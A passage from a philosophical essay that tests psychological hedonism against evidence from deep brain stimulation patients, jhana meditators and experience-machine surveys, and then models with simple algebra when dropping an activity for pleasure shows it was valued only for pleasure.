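Most people with implants in or near the reward system haven't behaved like Portenoy's patient. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* is based on interviews with 18 patients. Seven of them had unusually high spirits and energy for about two days after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, although two found it a bit too much. Like the German man, most would have accepted more of the feeling, but the high passed and they didn't control the voltage, so they never had the chance to organise their lives around it.

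When such implants work, patients tend to do more, because their illness had been holding them back. In a trial of stimulation in and around the nucleus accumbens, 20 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder saw their symptoms fall by a third on average over the following year, and their overall functioning improved. The researchers found no effect on personality traits. The patients returned to other pursuits, but their doctors had chosen settings to relieve symptoms, not to produce bliss.

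Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist and one of Synofzik's co-authors, treats depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, the same tract that rats persistently press levers to stimulate. Schlaepfer told Frank that he had never seen his patients become even mildly manic, and that the worst effect of too much current was a tingling feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. If his experience is typical, stimulating this tract does not automatically make a person ecstatic. The comparison with rats isn't exact, because the rats gave themselves short bursts, while doctors set the current for the patients.

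Helen Mayberg, a neurologist, expects that anyone who stimulates the reward system will "wind up with people who demand more and more current". She treats depression by stimulating a different area, area 25, a small part of the cortex that is active when people think of something sad. Her first patient, in 2003, felt a sudden calm that she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg says that her patients' lasting improvement comes gradually and has nothing to do with euphoria. One woman with a past drinking problem went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that there was nothing to wait for, and that the woman would have to find something to replace her symptoms.

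Some of the most recent work aims to reduce wanting. Ali Rezai and colleagues at West Virginia University have directed focused ultrasound, which needs no surgery, at the nucleus accumbens of people with severe addictions. In 2025 they reported that opioid cravings fell in a small trial. Such a treatment might help people return to work and family, but it provides little evidence about premise 2 because the device doesn't give patients pleasure.

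### How far the patients can stand in for everyone else

These patients were all ill, so they had a good deal less to give up than a healthy person with a job she enjoys. Someone with severe depression may get no pleasure from music or friends, so a device that lifts their mood would replace almost nothing they enjoy. A rat is more likely to neglect dry chow than sugar, and a depressed person's ordinary life may be more like the chow. Portenoy's patient had been in pain for ten years before she got a stimulator.

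The cases are also difficult to combine because the electrodes were in different places. Ecstasy came from stimulating the hippocampus in the woman with epilepsy, the amygdala in the veterans and the thalamus in Portenoy's patient. Surbeck and colleagues point out that even Heath's "septal region" includes several structures, among them parts of the reward system outside the septum. Takeuchi, Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, complain that many studies still use the word "septum" without specifying which part, although its parts have different connections and functions. Two patients with "septal" electrodes may therefore have been stimulating different areas, and one could have felt pleasure while the other felt only an urge.

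These cases are hard to interpret mainly because doctors have almost always controlled the device. B-19 had his button for hours, and the narcoleptic man had his for seventeen weeks. Only Portenoy's patient had years of nearly free access, and we can't tell from one unusual patient what people in general would do.

### Bliss without a device

Some healthy people can apparently produce intense pleasure whenever they like. The jhanas are states of deep absorption that Buddhist meditators enter by concentrating on a single object, such as the breath, and the early ones involve strong joy. Michael Hagerty and colleagues, in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013), recorded the brain activity of one very experienced meditator as he moved through these states. He reported extreme joy, and activity increased in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The researchers ruled out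 external stimulation and concluded that he was stimulating this system by thought alone.

An active nucleus accumbens doesn't prove that someone feels pleasure, because the region is also involved in wanting. The evidence that the meditator enjoyed the jhanas is mainly his own report. But he had no illness that the joy could have relieved, and no doctor controlled his access to it.

Practitioners generally deny that the jhanas make them lose interest in everything else. Some say that the pleasure is better than sex, but that they don't crave it and go for long periods without bothering to enter the states. Others admit that the joy can become a distraction, and teachers warn students against turning into "jhana junkies" who meditate only for the bliss. In the Buddhist tradition, the jhanas are meant to steady the mind so that it can gain insight, so teachers who give this warning assume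 that meditators should care about something else more.

Many monks who practise jhana have given up sex, careers and family life, usually before they learned to enter the states, because their tradition regards withdrawal from such pleasures as a condition for reaching them. Giving up these things in order to learn to meditate doesn't show that bliss replaced them, so these cases don't support premise 2.

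If the practitioners are right, the jhanas resemble the imagined device that produces liking without much wanting. That would be a counterexample to the idea that people drop everything once they can have great pleasure at will. A defender of premise 2 can reply that meditators are a select group. Learning the jhanas takes long training, and people who want quick pleasure probably give up early. Meditators who did lose interest in everything else might also be less likely to write about it. And entering a jhana still takes time and concentration, whereas Stock's pill would only have to be swallowed with water.

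## What do people say they would choose?

Nobody can enter an experience machine, so researchers describe one and ask people whether they would enter. Nozick expected most of his readers to refuse, and many philosophers agreed. The philosopher Dan Weijers lists 28 who wrote that the thought experiment refutes hedonism about well-being.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers reports an August 2012 survey of four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven stories about an experience machine. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original story, in which people spend two years at a time in the machine, 66 preferred reality and the other 16% would have plugged in. The philosophy and marketing students' answers did not differ significantly.

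### Reasons for refusing

Most students refused to use the machine in Nozick's version, as he expected, but many did so for reasons he had tried to rule out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 34% of those who refused showed what philosophers call imaginative resistance, which means they rejected something the story told them to assume. Some worried, for example, that the machine would break down, although the story implies that it works perfectly.

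Other readers add things that the story doesn't contain. Weijers found signs of this in 10% of the refusals, including those from students who called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia fairly objects that Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as one reason for refusing. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, a reason a hedonist could also give.

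It is hard to know how these students would have answered if they had accepted the story as written. If nobody belongs to both of the first two groups, those groups make up about 29 of the 66 students who refused. Excluding them leaves 37 who refused and 13 who accepted, still nearly three to one. But if all 29 would have plugged in without their worries, acceptance would have been 53%.

Professional philosophers seem to do no better. In a study published in 2018, Guido Löhr gave several versions of the story to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Löhr judged that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the other people who did, had rejected part of the story or added to it. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," and another wrote that a girlfriend would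 be sad.

Löhr counts such answers as failures because the question is what would be best for the person choosing, and Nozick lets everyone else plug in too. That is reasonable in an argument about well-being, since a choice a parent makes for a son's sake may not reveal what makes the parent's own life go well. But psychological hedonism is a claim about motives, and a parent who turns down bliss for a child's sake seems to want something besides pleasure. The refusal is evidence against premise 4 unless a hedonist can explain it another way.

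### Status quo bias

People might also refuse the machine because they are used to living in reality. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this status quo bias with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and could then swap it for the other at no cost. Because the rewards were assigned at random, one would expect about half of the students to want the other one, but only about 10% swapped.

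In the second example, one group of electricity customers had a reliable but expensive supply, and another had a cheaper one that failed more often. When researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability, 60% of one group and 58% of the other preferred the combination they already had. Only 6% of each group wanted what the other group had. One explanation is that people value a gain about half as much as avoiding an equal loss.

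Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. The test presents the option people had rejected as their current situation. People who refuse the experience machine because they value reality should want to leave when they learn that they are already inside one, while those who refuse because they prefer what they have should want to stay.

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, published a test of this kind. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the story he gave to undergraduates. A man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to the door one Saturday morning and explains that someone has connected your brain to an experience machine by mistake. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay and forget the conversation. There were about 24 students in each group, and each group learned something different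 about the life outside:

| What the students learned about their real life | Would leave | Would stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| It is not at all like the life they know | 41% | 59% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Some summaries present the 13% as De Brigard's general result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, reports that the share who chose reality fell to 13% when people imagined already being in the machine, but does not mention the prison. The figure represents three of 24 students, and most people would avoid a maximum security prison whether or not a machine was involved. Among students told nothing about their real lives, a small majority chose to leave the machine.

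A better argument for using the prison result compares it with a survey by Hindriks and Douven, cited in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi 2021). In that survey, 29% of people said they would enter an ordinary experience machine, and 26% said they would enter one to escape a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. Real life is also bleak in De Brigard's prison story, but there 87% said they would stay in the machine. The samples and wording differ, but such a large gap suggests that it matters a great deal whether people start inside or outside the machine.

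De Brigard thinks his students valued the life they had, even though it was virtual. That could explain why half of them turned down a fortune in Monaco, but not why 13 of the 24 students who knew nothing about their real lives gave up a familiar life for an unknown one. They may have cared about living in reality, though some may have been curious or hoped for something better. With only 24 students, the true share who would leave could easily be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters. De Brigard (2025) later adds risk aversion to the possible explanations in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. Someone who dislikes risk might stay out of a machine, or stay in one, because they don't know what the other life would be like.

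### Losing the people one knows

Leaving De Brigard's machine means losing every friend and relative you have known. The philosopher Basil Smith argues that this may explain why so many of the students chose to stay, and that their choice may have been sensible. Wanting to keep your own family doesn't seem to be a mistake, unlike overvaluing a mug because it is yours. Smith gave a similar story to a more varied group in two countries, stressing that leaving would mean starting a new life in reality, and 71% chose to stay.

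In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much relationships matter. He asked people to imagine being offered a permanent place in an experience machine in 2062. Life inside would be just as long, but far more enjoyable and free of illness and disability. Each machine served only one person, so they would never meet anyone real again, though they would seem to meet improved versions of their favourite people. Of 140 Americans he recruited online, 42% said accepting would be best for them.

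Another 101 people read the same story, except that their family and friends had all accepted places in machines of their own, so they would lose contact either way. This time 68% said they should accept.

Many people therefore seem to choose reality partly because of who else is in it. Someone might refuse the first offer because she wants her actual sister and not an improved copy, and accept the second because her sister has gone. But the second offer also makes real life lonelier, which would give someone who cared only about her own experience more reason to accept it too. The rise from 42% to 68% doesn't show which of these reasons people had. The other 32% still refused, even though nobody they knew was left in reality and the machine offered them a happier life. Some of them presumably valued reality for its own sake, or at least distrusted the machine.

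In the first version, people who had felt depressed during the previous week were more likely to accept, as were those interested in virtual reality. A depressed person may have less to lose by leaving ordinary life, like the patients with electrodes. Weijers warns that some of these patterns could be due to chance, because he tested many possible influences without correcting for the number of tests.

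### Choosing for a stranger

In his earlier survey, Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about someone else. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else.

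This time 54.5% chose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gives the number of students as 82, but no whole number out of 82 rounds to 54.5%. Weijers's own notes mention 77 respondents, and 42 out of 77 does round to 54.5%.

Acceptance was far higher than the 16% for Nozick's story, but the two stories differ in several ways. Weijers later divided a gap of about 40 percentage points into three parts. Removing details he considered irrelevant from Nozick's story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and having the stranger's life already divided between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last part comes directly from changing the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, as Weijers intended, but people may care less whether a stranger lives in reality than whether they themselves do.

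Weijers ran an earlier version in 2011, in which students read that people in the machine still made their own decisions. In the later version, they read that people only felt as if they did. In the earlier version, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. The share was about six points lower in the later version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If autonomy had been the students' main concern, one might expect a larger drop.

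Rowland objects that Boris would be happier in the machine than in reality. A student could think that living in reality makes Boris's life better and still recommend the machine, because they think the extra pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. Weijers's result therefore shows that many people would give up reality for enough pleasure, but not that they think reality is worth nothing.

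Rowland then asked 81 people recruited online whether a hypothetical man, Boris, should choose a new life in the machine or a new life in reality. The two lives would be equally long and equally happy. Half of Boris's best experiences had come from the machine and half from reality, and he would not go on living unless he chose one of the new lives, so neither option would preserve the status quo. Of the 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

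The survey had no option for people who thought the two lives equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist should think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the result. Rowland replies that he asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. He adds that people with no preference should have chosen each option about equally often. If so, the eight choices for the machine suggest that few people had no preference.

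Rowland's reply makes it unlikely that most of his respondents were indifferent. But it can't show how strongly they preferred reality, because Boris gave up nothing by choosing it. Someone who valued reality only slightly, or merely suspected that it had some value, would have given the same answer as someone who would give up years of happiness for it.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists use such surveys to argue that there is no widespread intuition in favour of reality. They are right that refusal is not nearly unanimous, since between 16% and 42% of respondents would accept some version of the machine for themselves, even with their families still in reality. But Rowland's respondents overwhelmingly preferred the real life when happiness was equal, and many of Weijers's respondents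 refused a much happier life in a machine. The mirror argument doesn't need a large majority, because it requires only one person who wants something besides experience. It would fail if every refusal came from distrust or habit, which the surveys make less likely but don't rule out.

### A pill instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven also asked people to imagine a daily pill, which is much closer to a stimulation device than the experience machine is. The pill would make their experiences "almost exclusively pleasurable" for the rest of their lives, with no long-term harm to their health. More people said they would take the pill (53%) than enter the experience machine (29%).

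A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may account for some of the increase. Buscicchi thinks it matters more that people who take the pill stay in touch with reality. The pill changes how their lives feel, but they keep the same friends and jobs and gain no false beliefs about either. That makes the pill a better test of Stock's forecast than any experience machine, since Stock's pills were meant to provide the joy of discovery, not a simulated laboratory.

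Many people in this survey would have agreed with Stock, and many with Yudkowsky. The pill would not have cut anyone off from reality, so that can't be why 47% refused it. Buscicchi suggests that the choice is between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. A woman might refuse because she doesn't want to feel cheerful at her father's funeral. Others may have feared becoming dependent on the pill, or doubted that it was as safe as described.

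Premise 2 says that people with a stimulation device would stop doing the activity it replaced. The 53% acceptance rate for Hindriks and Douven's pill doesn't establish this, because the pill makes experiences pleasant and a person still needs some experiences to have. A teacher could take it every morning to enjoy her lessons more. Premise 2 depends on whether she would keep teaching if the pill made lying on the sofa just as pleasant, since pleasure would then give her no reason to prefer teaching. Asking people who accept the pill which activities they would keep would therefore test the premise more directly than asking whether they would take it.

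### Why a stated choice may not predict behaviour

In 2011 Smith argued that all surveys of this kind are bound to fail, because a student filling in a form doesn't feel what someone standing in front of the machine would feel, and those feelings could change the choice. Weijers replied in *We can test the experience machine* (2012). As Buscicchi summarises the reply, people who don't face a real choice are likely to judge more rationally because strong emotions don't get in the way. Smith answered in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* that without the right emotions such tests are "almost worthless".

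Each of them may be right about a different question. A calm answer may well be better for finding out what people think is good for them. But Premise 2 is a prediction about what people would do, and they would act with whatever fear or excitement they felt at the time. The Boris surveys don't even ask respondents what they would do themselves. Weijers's 2018 survey asks what would be best for them, and many people don't go to the dentist even though they believe it would be good for them.

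Surveys might overstate or understate how many people would accept a device. Some people who accept a machine in a survey would probably lose their nerve when they saw the tank. Others who refuse a stimulation device in a survey might use one if they had it at home. Portenoy's patient begged others to limit her access to her stimulator and soon demanded it back, so her answer to a survey might have depended on when she gave it. The German patient had already experienced stimulation at 4 volts when he asked to be a little happier. Almost nobody who answers a survey has had such an experience, so the answers are better evidence of whether people would accept a device when first offered it than of whether they would stop everything else after trying it.

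It is also uncertain how far these answers apply to people in general. De Brigard and Weijers first surveyed students, and Rowland and Weijers later used online workers. Buscicchi replies that students are suitable because the surveys are meant to check philosophers' claims about what reasonable people think, not to describe humanity. But premise 4 of the argument from direct stimulation is a claim about humanity, and a few hundred students and online workers are a narrow basis for it.

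People's use of virtual worlds gives some evidence of how they behave. De Brigard discusses Second Life, an online world in which users control characters they design, and notes that some users find meaning and fulfilment there. This suggests that people can value an activity that doesn't take place in the physical world. But these users know they are using a computer, and they can talk to other real people and log out, so they might still refuse to enter Nozick's tank.

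## If people would drop an activity, did they value it only for the experience?

Suppose a biologist buys a stimulation device and never goes back to her laboratory. Premise 3 implies that she had valued research only for the pleasure it gave her. This inference is the replacement test, and people often apply it to each other. For example, if a man drives to work every day, but starts walking and stops using his car once his firm moves next door to his house, people would conclude that he had valued driving only as a way to get to work.

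If a commuter stops driving once he can walk to work, he may have driven only to get there. But there are other possible explanations, such as that he enjoyed the drive a little, though not enough to spend forty minutes and the petrol on it. We discount that possibility partly because we know that commuters complain about the traffic and very few of them drive to the office on a Sunday for fun.

Aristotle used something like the opposite of the replacement test, which supplies the pleasure and makes the activity unnecessary. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he claimed that people would choose to see, remember, know and be virtuous "even if no pleasure resulted". His version is more direct, because a person who goes on learning without any pleasure must have some other reason to learn. But he only asserted what people would choose. He also thought that nobody could have a musician's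 pleasure without being a musician. If he was right, no device could supply the pleasure of playing music, and the replacement test could not be carried out.

### The test in numbers

Suppose an hour of research gives the biologist 6 units of pleasure. She also values finding things out for its own sake, and this final value adds 3 units, for a total of 9. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such things exactly, but we can use them to check the inference against a case where we already know the answer.

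Now she gets a device that gives 20 units of pleasure an hour while she lies still. She chooses the device over research, because it is worth 20 to her and research is worth 9. The replacement test would wrongly imply that she had valued research only for the pleasure, when a third of its value to her was final value.

If she turns the device down to 6 units an hour, it gives exactly as much pleasure as research does. She then goes back to the laboratory, because research has a total value of 9 to her and the device has 6. Her values are the same at both settings. Rowland thinks many people have values like hers, and calls their view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism".

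A little algebra shows how much we can learn from her stopping. Let *p* be the pleasure of an hour's research, *f* its final value, *c* the cost of the effort, and *d* the pleasure of an hour on the device. She stops when

*d* > *p* + *f* − *c*, which is the same as *f* < *d* − *p* + *c*.

Suppose the effort of research subtracts 2 units. If she gives up research for the device at 20 units, we learn only that the final value of research to her is less than 20 − 6 + 2, or 16. She would make the same choice even if that value were far more than the 3 units she actually attaches to it. If she gave up research for the device at 6 units, we would learn that the final value of research to her was less than 2.

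A stronger device therefore makes people more likely to stop an activity, but their stopping is then weaker evidence of why they valued it. The more fun Stock's pills were, the weaker the evidence would be that scientists who took them had only ever wanted the joy.

The sums also depend on the tenth hour on the device being as good as the first. If the pleasure fell to 5 units by the third hour, the biologist would use the device for two hours and then go to work, and it would be hard to say whether she had dropped research.

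### A device that runs in the background

Using either version of the device takes time she could spend on research. Suppose instead that a device runs in the background and keeps her pleasure at 20 units an hour whatever she is doing. Pleasure then gives her no reason to choose one activity over another. An hour of research is worth 20 + 3 − 2, or 21, and an hour on the sofa is worth 20. She continues her research because its final value of 3 exceeds its downside of 2.

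A colleague has the same device but values finding things out at only 1 unit. For him an hour of research is worth 20 + 1 − 2, or 19, so he goes home to the sofa. He too had valued research partly for its own sake, and his stopping shows only that he valued it this way by less than the 2 units he would lose by continuing.

The 2 units lost by doing research must stand for something other than unpleasant feelings, such as the harm that late nights do to his health, because the device holds pleasure at 20 units however tedious the work is. Without such drawbacks, even the colleague would go on working, and someone who stopped would show that research had no final value for him, unless he had found something better to do.

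Someone who would drop an activity once a device supplied the pleasure may well have valued it for its own sake. Suppose an hour of research gives a biologist 6 units of pleasure and 3 of final value, which is the value she places on it for its own sake. An hour teaching her son the cello gives her 2 units of pleasure and 5 of final value. Subtracting 2 units for the effort each takes, she prefers research by 7 to 5. If a device in the background gives her 20 units of pleasure in place of what either activity would give, research is worth 21 and the cello 23, so she switches to the cello. She seems to fail the replacement test because she gives up research when her pleasure comes from elsewhere, but she did value research for its own sake and gave it up for something she values more in the same way.

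### Pearce's raised baseline

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since 1995 for using genetic engineering to raise everyone's hedonic set-point, the level of happiness around which a person's mood varies. This resembles the background device. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview, he says that raising the set-point "doesn't oblige you to change your values" or your relationships. He asks people to imagine waking up tomorrow in an extremely good mood. His real example is Jo Cameron, whom he describes as unusually happy by nature but not uniformly so.

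That last distinction separates Pearce's proposal from a device that holds pleasure constant. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) objects to direct brain stimulation because it is "uniformly rewarding". He thinks intelligence requires sensitivity to good and bad news, so he wants people to feel better at some times than at others, even if their worst moments are better than anyone's best moments today.

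The difference matters a great deal for what people would do. Suppose the sofa normally gives 2 units of pleasure an hour, and compare a device that fixes everyone's pleasure at 20 with a genetic change that adds 20 to whatever they would have felt:

| | Research, for the biologist | Research, for her colleague | The sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 | 6 + 1 − 2 = 5 | 2 |
| Pleasure fixed at 20 | 20 + 3 − 2 = 21 | 20 + 1 − 2 = 19 | 20 |
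| Pleasure raised by 20 | 26 + 3 − 2 = 27 | 26 + 1 − 2 = 25 | 22 |

Both scientists keep working after the genetic change, because research is still 4 units more pleasant than the sofa. This supports Pearce's claim that people could be much happier and keep their pursuits. But we could not learn from his proposal why they had those pursuits, because a person who cared only about pleasure would also continue with research, by 24 to 22.

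The example adds the same amount to every pleasure, but a real change might not. Pearce says the dips in a blissful life "need not be deep". If research gave 20.5 units of pleasure and the sofa gave 20, the colleague would stay on the sofa, because the totals would be 19.5 for research and 20 for the sofa. The shallower the dips, the more people's choices would depend on what they value apart from pleasure. In his interview with Joy, Pearce also calls the continuity "the homely story I tell a conservative audience", and expects that in practice the change would transform life beyond our imagination.

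His point about sensitivity raises a further problem for the background device. A researcher normally feels some frustration when an experiment is making no progress and some excitement when it starts to work. If she felt equally wonderful in both cases, she might work badly or gradually leave the project without deciding to. Her leaving would therefore not show how much she had cared about the result.

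### When the joy and the discovery count together

The discussion so far has assumed that pleasure and discovery each add separately to the value of an hour's research. But in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky writes that his moral intuition "appears to require both the objective and subjective component" for something, such as a discovery, to have full value.

We can write this as a product. Let *D* be how much the biologist finds out in an hour and *J* the joy she has. On the additive view the hour is worth *D* + *J*. On the joint view it is worth *D* × *J*, which we can divide by 2 so that an ordinary hour, with *D* = 3 and *J* = 6, comes to 9 on both. The last column gives a mixed view, on which joy has some value alone and more when there is a discovery to go with it:

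| | Sum: *D* + *J* | Product: *D* × *J* / 2 | Mixed: *J* + *D* × *J* / 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with joy (*D* = 3, *J* = 6) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The pill (*D* = 0, *J* = 20) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Research without joy (*D* = 3, *J* = 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the biologist valued only the product of joy and discovery, she would refuse Stock's pill however strong it was, because any amount of joy multiplied by zero discovery is zero. But the strict product doesn't fit even Yudkowsky's values, since he says he values not having a headache, which requires no discovery. The mixed view allows for this, although with these numbers it implies he would take the pill. He could still refuse it if he gave much less weight to pleasure that isn't about anything.

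The mixed view makes it hard to infer values from choices. A biologist with those values would leave research for the pill, because an hour on the pill is worth 20 units to her and an ordinary hour of research is worth 9. She would also see no point in research that gave her no joy. The replacement test and Aristotle's test would therefore both suggest that she did not care about discovery for its own sake, even though 3 of those 9 units are there because her joy comes with a real discovery.

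If her values are joint, her response to a background device depends on how it works. If it made her enjoy each real finding more, research would become more valuable to her and she would do more of it. If it gave her a general euphoria that kept her from enjoying her findings, she might see no point in research and stop, but only because the device had taken away half of what she wanted.

Philosophers have long argued about whether the value of a whole always equals the sum of the values of its parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, calls value additive if it does. G. E. Moore denied in 1903 that value is additive and called the exceptions "organic unities". One of Brown's examples is a knife and fork, which are very useful together although either is of limited use alone.

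Brown also discusses a criticism by Shelly Kagan that applies to the replacement test. James Rachels had described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One does so, while the other finds the boy already drowning and watches. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in other cases either. Kagan objected that this assumes additivity, meaning that a factor contributes the same amount in every case. A factor that makes no difference in one case may matter in another. Premise 3 relies on a similar assumption. Even if discovery adds nothing for someone who already has 20 units of bliss, it may add a good deal to an ordinary day in the laboratory.

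Brown thinks the dispute about additivity is often less important than it looks. He argues that it matters only when the parts can exist on their own, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. Joy at a discovery can't exist without a discovery, or at least a belief in one. If Brown is right, it may be pointless to ask how much of the value belongs to the joy and how much to the discovery. We could still ask how the biologist ranks the things she could actually have, such as a discovery she enjoys, a discovery she doesn't enjoy, and an hour of euphoria with no discovery.

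### Other reasons for stopping

All these calculations assume that people do what they value most. But people often do things they value less, and a stimulation device would create several new ways for that to happen.

The biologist might stop work because the device makes her crave more current, as some electrodes apparently do. Pearce (2026) suggests in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* that GLP-1 drugs reduce craving without directly dulling pleasure. If so, researchers could in principle give her one and see whether she went back to work.

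The biologist might also use the device out of weakness of will, which doesn't require any unusual craving. A student who means to read a novel before bed looks at his phone until two in the morning because it is already in his hand, and regrets it the next day. He may still care more about the novel. A device by the bed would be at least as tempting as the phone. If the biologist used it every day and always wished afterwards that she had gone to work, her behaviour would be poor evidence that she had never cared about her work.

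Her desires might change as well. Kaufman points out that someone stimulated against their will might, after experiencing it, strongly want it to continue. That later preference can't show what the person wanted before, whether or not it deserves more weight than the earlier one. If Yudkowsky took one of Stock's pills by accident and never wrote another essay, we would learn something about the pill but have no new reason to think he had been writing essays for the pleasure.

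People with mistaken beliefs may even drop an activity that they valued for more than the experience. Suppose a discovery pill convinces the biologist that she has found the cause of a disease. She stops looking because she wanted to find the cause and thinks she has. The same could happen with the holodecks that worry Yudkowsky. A man may leave his friends for simulated people because he believes the simulated people are real and like him. He has dropped his friends, but he still wanted the company of other people.

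### When stopping would be good evidence

The man who gave up driving is a convincing case because none of these complications arises. Walking gets him to the same office, he neither craves the walk nor believes anything false about it, and the office move did not change what he wanted. If he also would not drive on a free Sunday, when he would give up almost nothing to do so, he probably never valued driving for its own sake.

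For pleasure, the nearest equivalent would be a background device, or one that gave no more pleasure than the activity it replaced. Someone or something else would have to supply the activity's other results, so that a cook's family, for example, still had dinner. The person would need to know what the device did, be able to switch it off without a struggle, and make the same choice after a few days without it. They would also have to remain able to enjoy the activity itself, in case they valued the activity and the enjoyment only together. Finally, continuing the activity would have to be very little burden, and the person would need to have nothing more valuable to do instead.

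A man who eats toffee alone in the evening could meet these conditions fairly easily. If his pleasure were the same with or without toffee, and he left the bag unopened for a year, we could reasonably conclude that he had eaten it for the taste. Research and raising a child are much harder to test, because they take years of effort and always compete with other things worth doing. People might value them greatly and still give them up because they required too much effort or left too little time for other things. For such activities, we would learn more if people continued than if they stopped, provided that they were not continuing out of habit.

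Even a clear result about toffee would apply only to toffee. Yudkowsky gives the example of laws against oral sex, where he thinks lawmakers would have done better to say "whatever turns you on". He accepts that in such a case it is a mistake to care about anything except people's happiness, but he denies that this shows all values reduce to happiness, because the same would have to be true of everything else.

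Yudkowsky also thinks that, for any one activity, a hedonist has to meet a higher standard than people usually notice. The rival of psychological hedonism is the view that people have several ultimate aims, including pleasure. Hardly anyone thinks people are indifferent to pleasure, so it doesn't help the hedonist to show that pleasure is one aim, or even the main one. As Yudkowsky puts it, "it must be the only consequent". He took the point from a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson.

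In the worked example, pleasure makes up 6 of the 9 units that the biologist gets from an hour of research. For hedonism to be true, the other 3 would have to be zero, and everyone would have to value everything they do only for pleasure. Her choice to leave research for a pill worth 20 units doesn't show this, because a scientist who also wanted to find things out would make the same choice as one who wanted only pleasure.

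## If people would refuse, can a hedonist explain it?

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is no kind of person at all, neither brave nor cowardly. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, many people want to stay open to a reality deeper than anything people could make, and the machine offers only what people have made. Nozick thinks this desire helps explain the fierce arguments about psychoactive drugs, which some people regard as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality.

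A psychological hedonist can't accept these reasons as they stand, because each describes an ultimate desire for something other than pleasure. The hedonist has to show that people who refuse the machine are really moved by pleasure or pain.

### The transformation machine and the result machine

Nozick tries to find out what the tank lacks by imagining other machines that each supply one missing thing. One of them, the transformation machine, turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, as long as she is still herself. A timid woman could become brave and then enter the tank. Nozick says that surely nobody would do this, and concludes that people care about something besides their experiences and their character.

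The result machine produces whatever results its user would have produced in the world. While she lies in the tank, her novel appears in the shops and her vaccine reaches patients, so she still makes a difference. Nozick finds it most disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them. He suggests that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

The transformation machine may not separate character from action as neatly as intended. A woman who wants to be brave probably wants to act bravely when something frightening happens, and nothing frightening can really happen to her in the tank. She could refuse to plug in after her transformation because her courage would be useless there, even if character were all she cared about apart from experience. The result machine is more useful because it removes a common practical reason for staying out, which is concern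 for the novel's readers or the patients.

### Does the thought of the tank put people off?

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson suggest how a hedonist could explain a refusal. A woman considering the machine would have a more pleasant life in the tank, but she feels bad when she imagines it and better when she imagines carrying on as she is. If how she feels while deciding determines her choice, she will refuse, whether or not she has any ultimate desire for reality.

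Nozick had already asked what a few moments of distress could matter compared with a lifetime of bliss. Suppose the machine gives 15 more units of pleasure an hour than ordinary life, for 16 waking hours a day over 40 years. That adds up to about 3.5 million extra units over 233,600 hours. Five minutes of distress would have to be as bad as 42 million units an hour to outweigh that gain, so someone who simply added up her expected pleasure would plug in.

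People often don't add things up this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some people never overcome a fear of flying, although they would love to visit another continent. It says that people plausibly refuse the machine partly to avoid immediate displeasure, and that researchers could test how much this matters. One test would be to ask people to sign up today for a machine they would enter in ten years. People who put off the dentist will often book an appointment for next month, so if distress about entering were the main obstacle, many people who refuse to plug in now should be willing to sign up.

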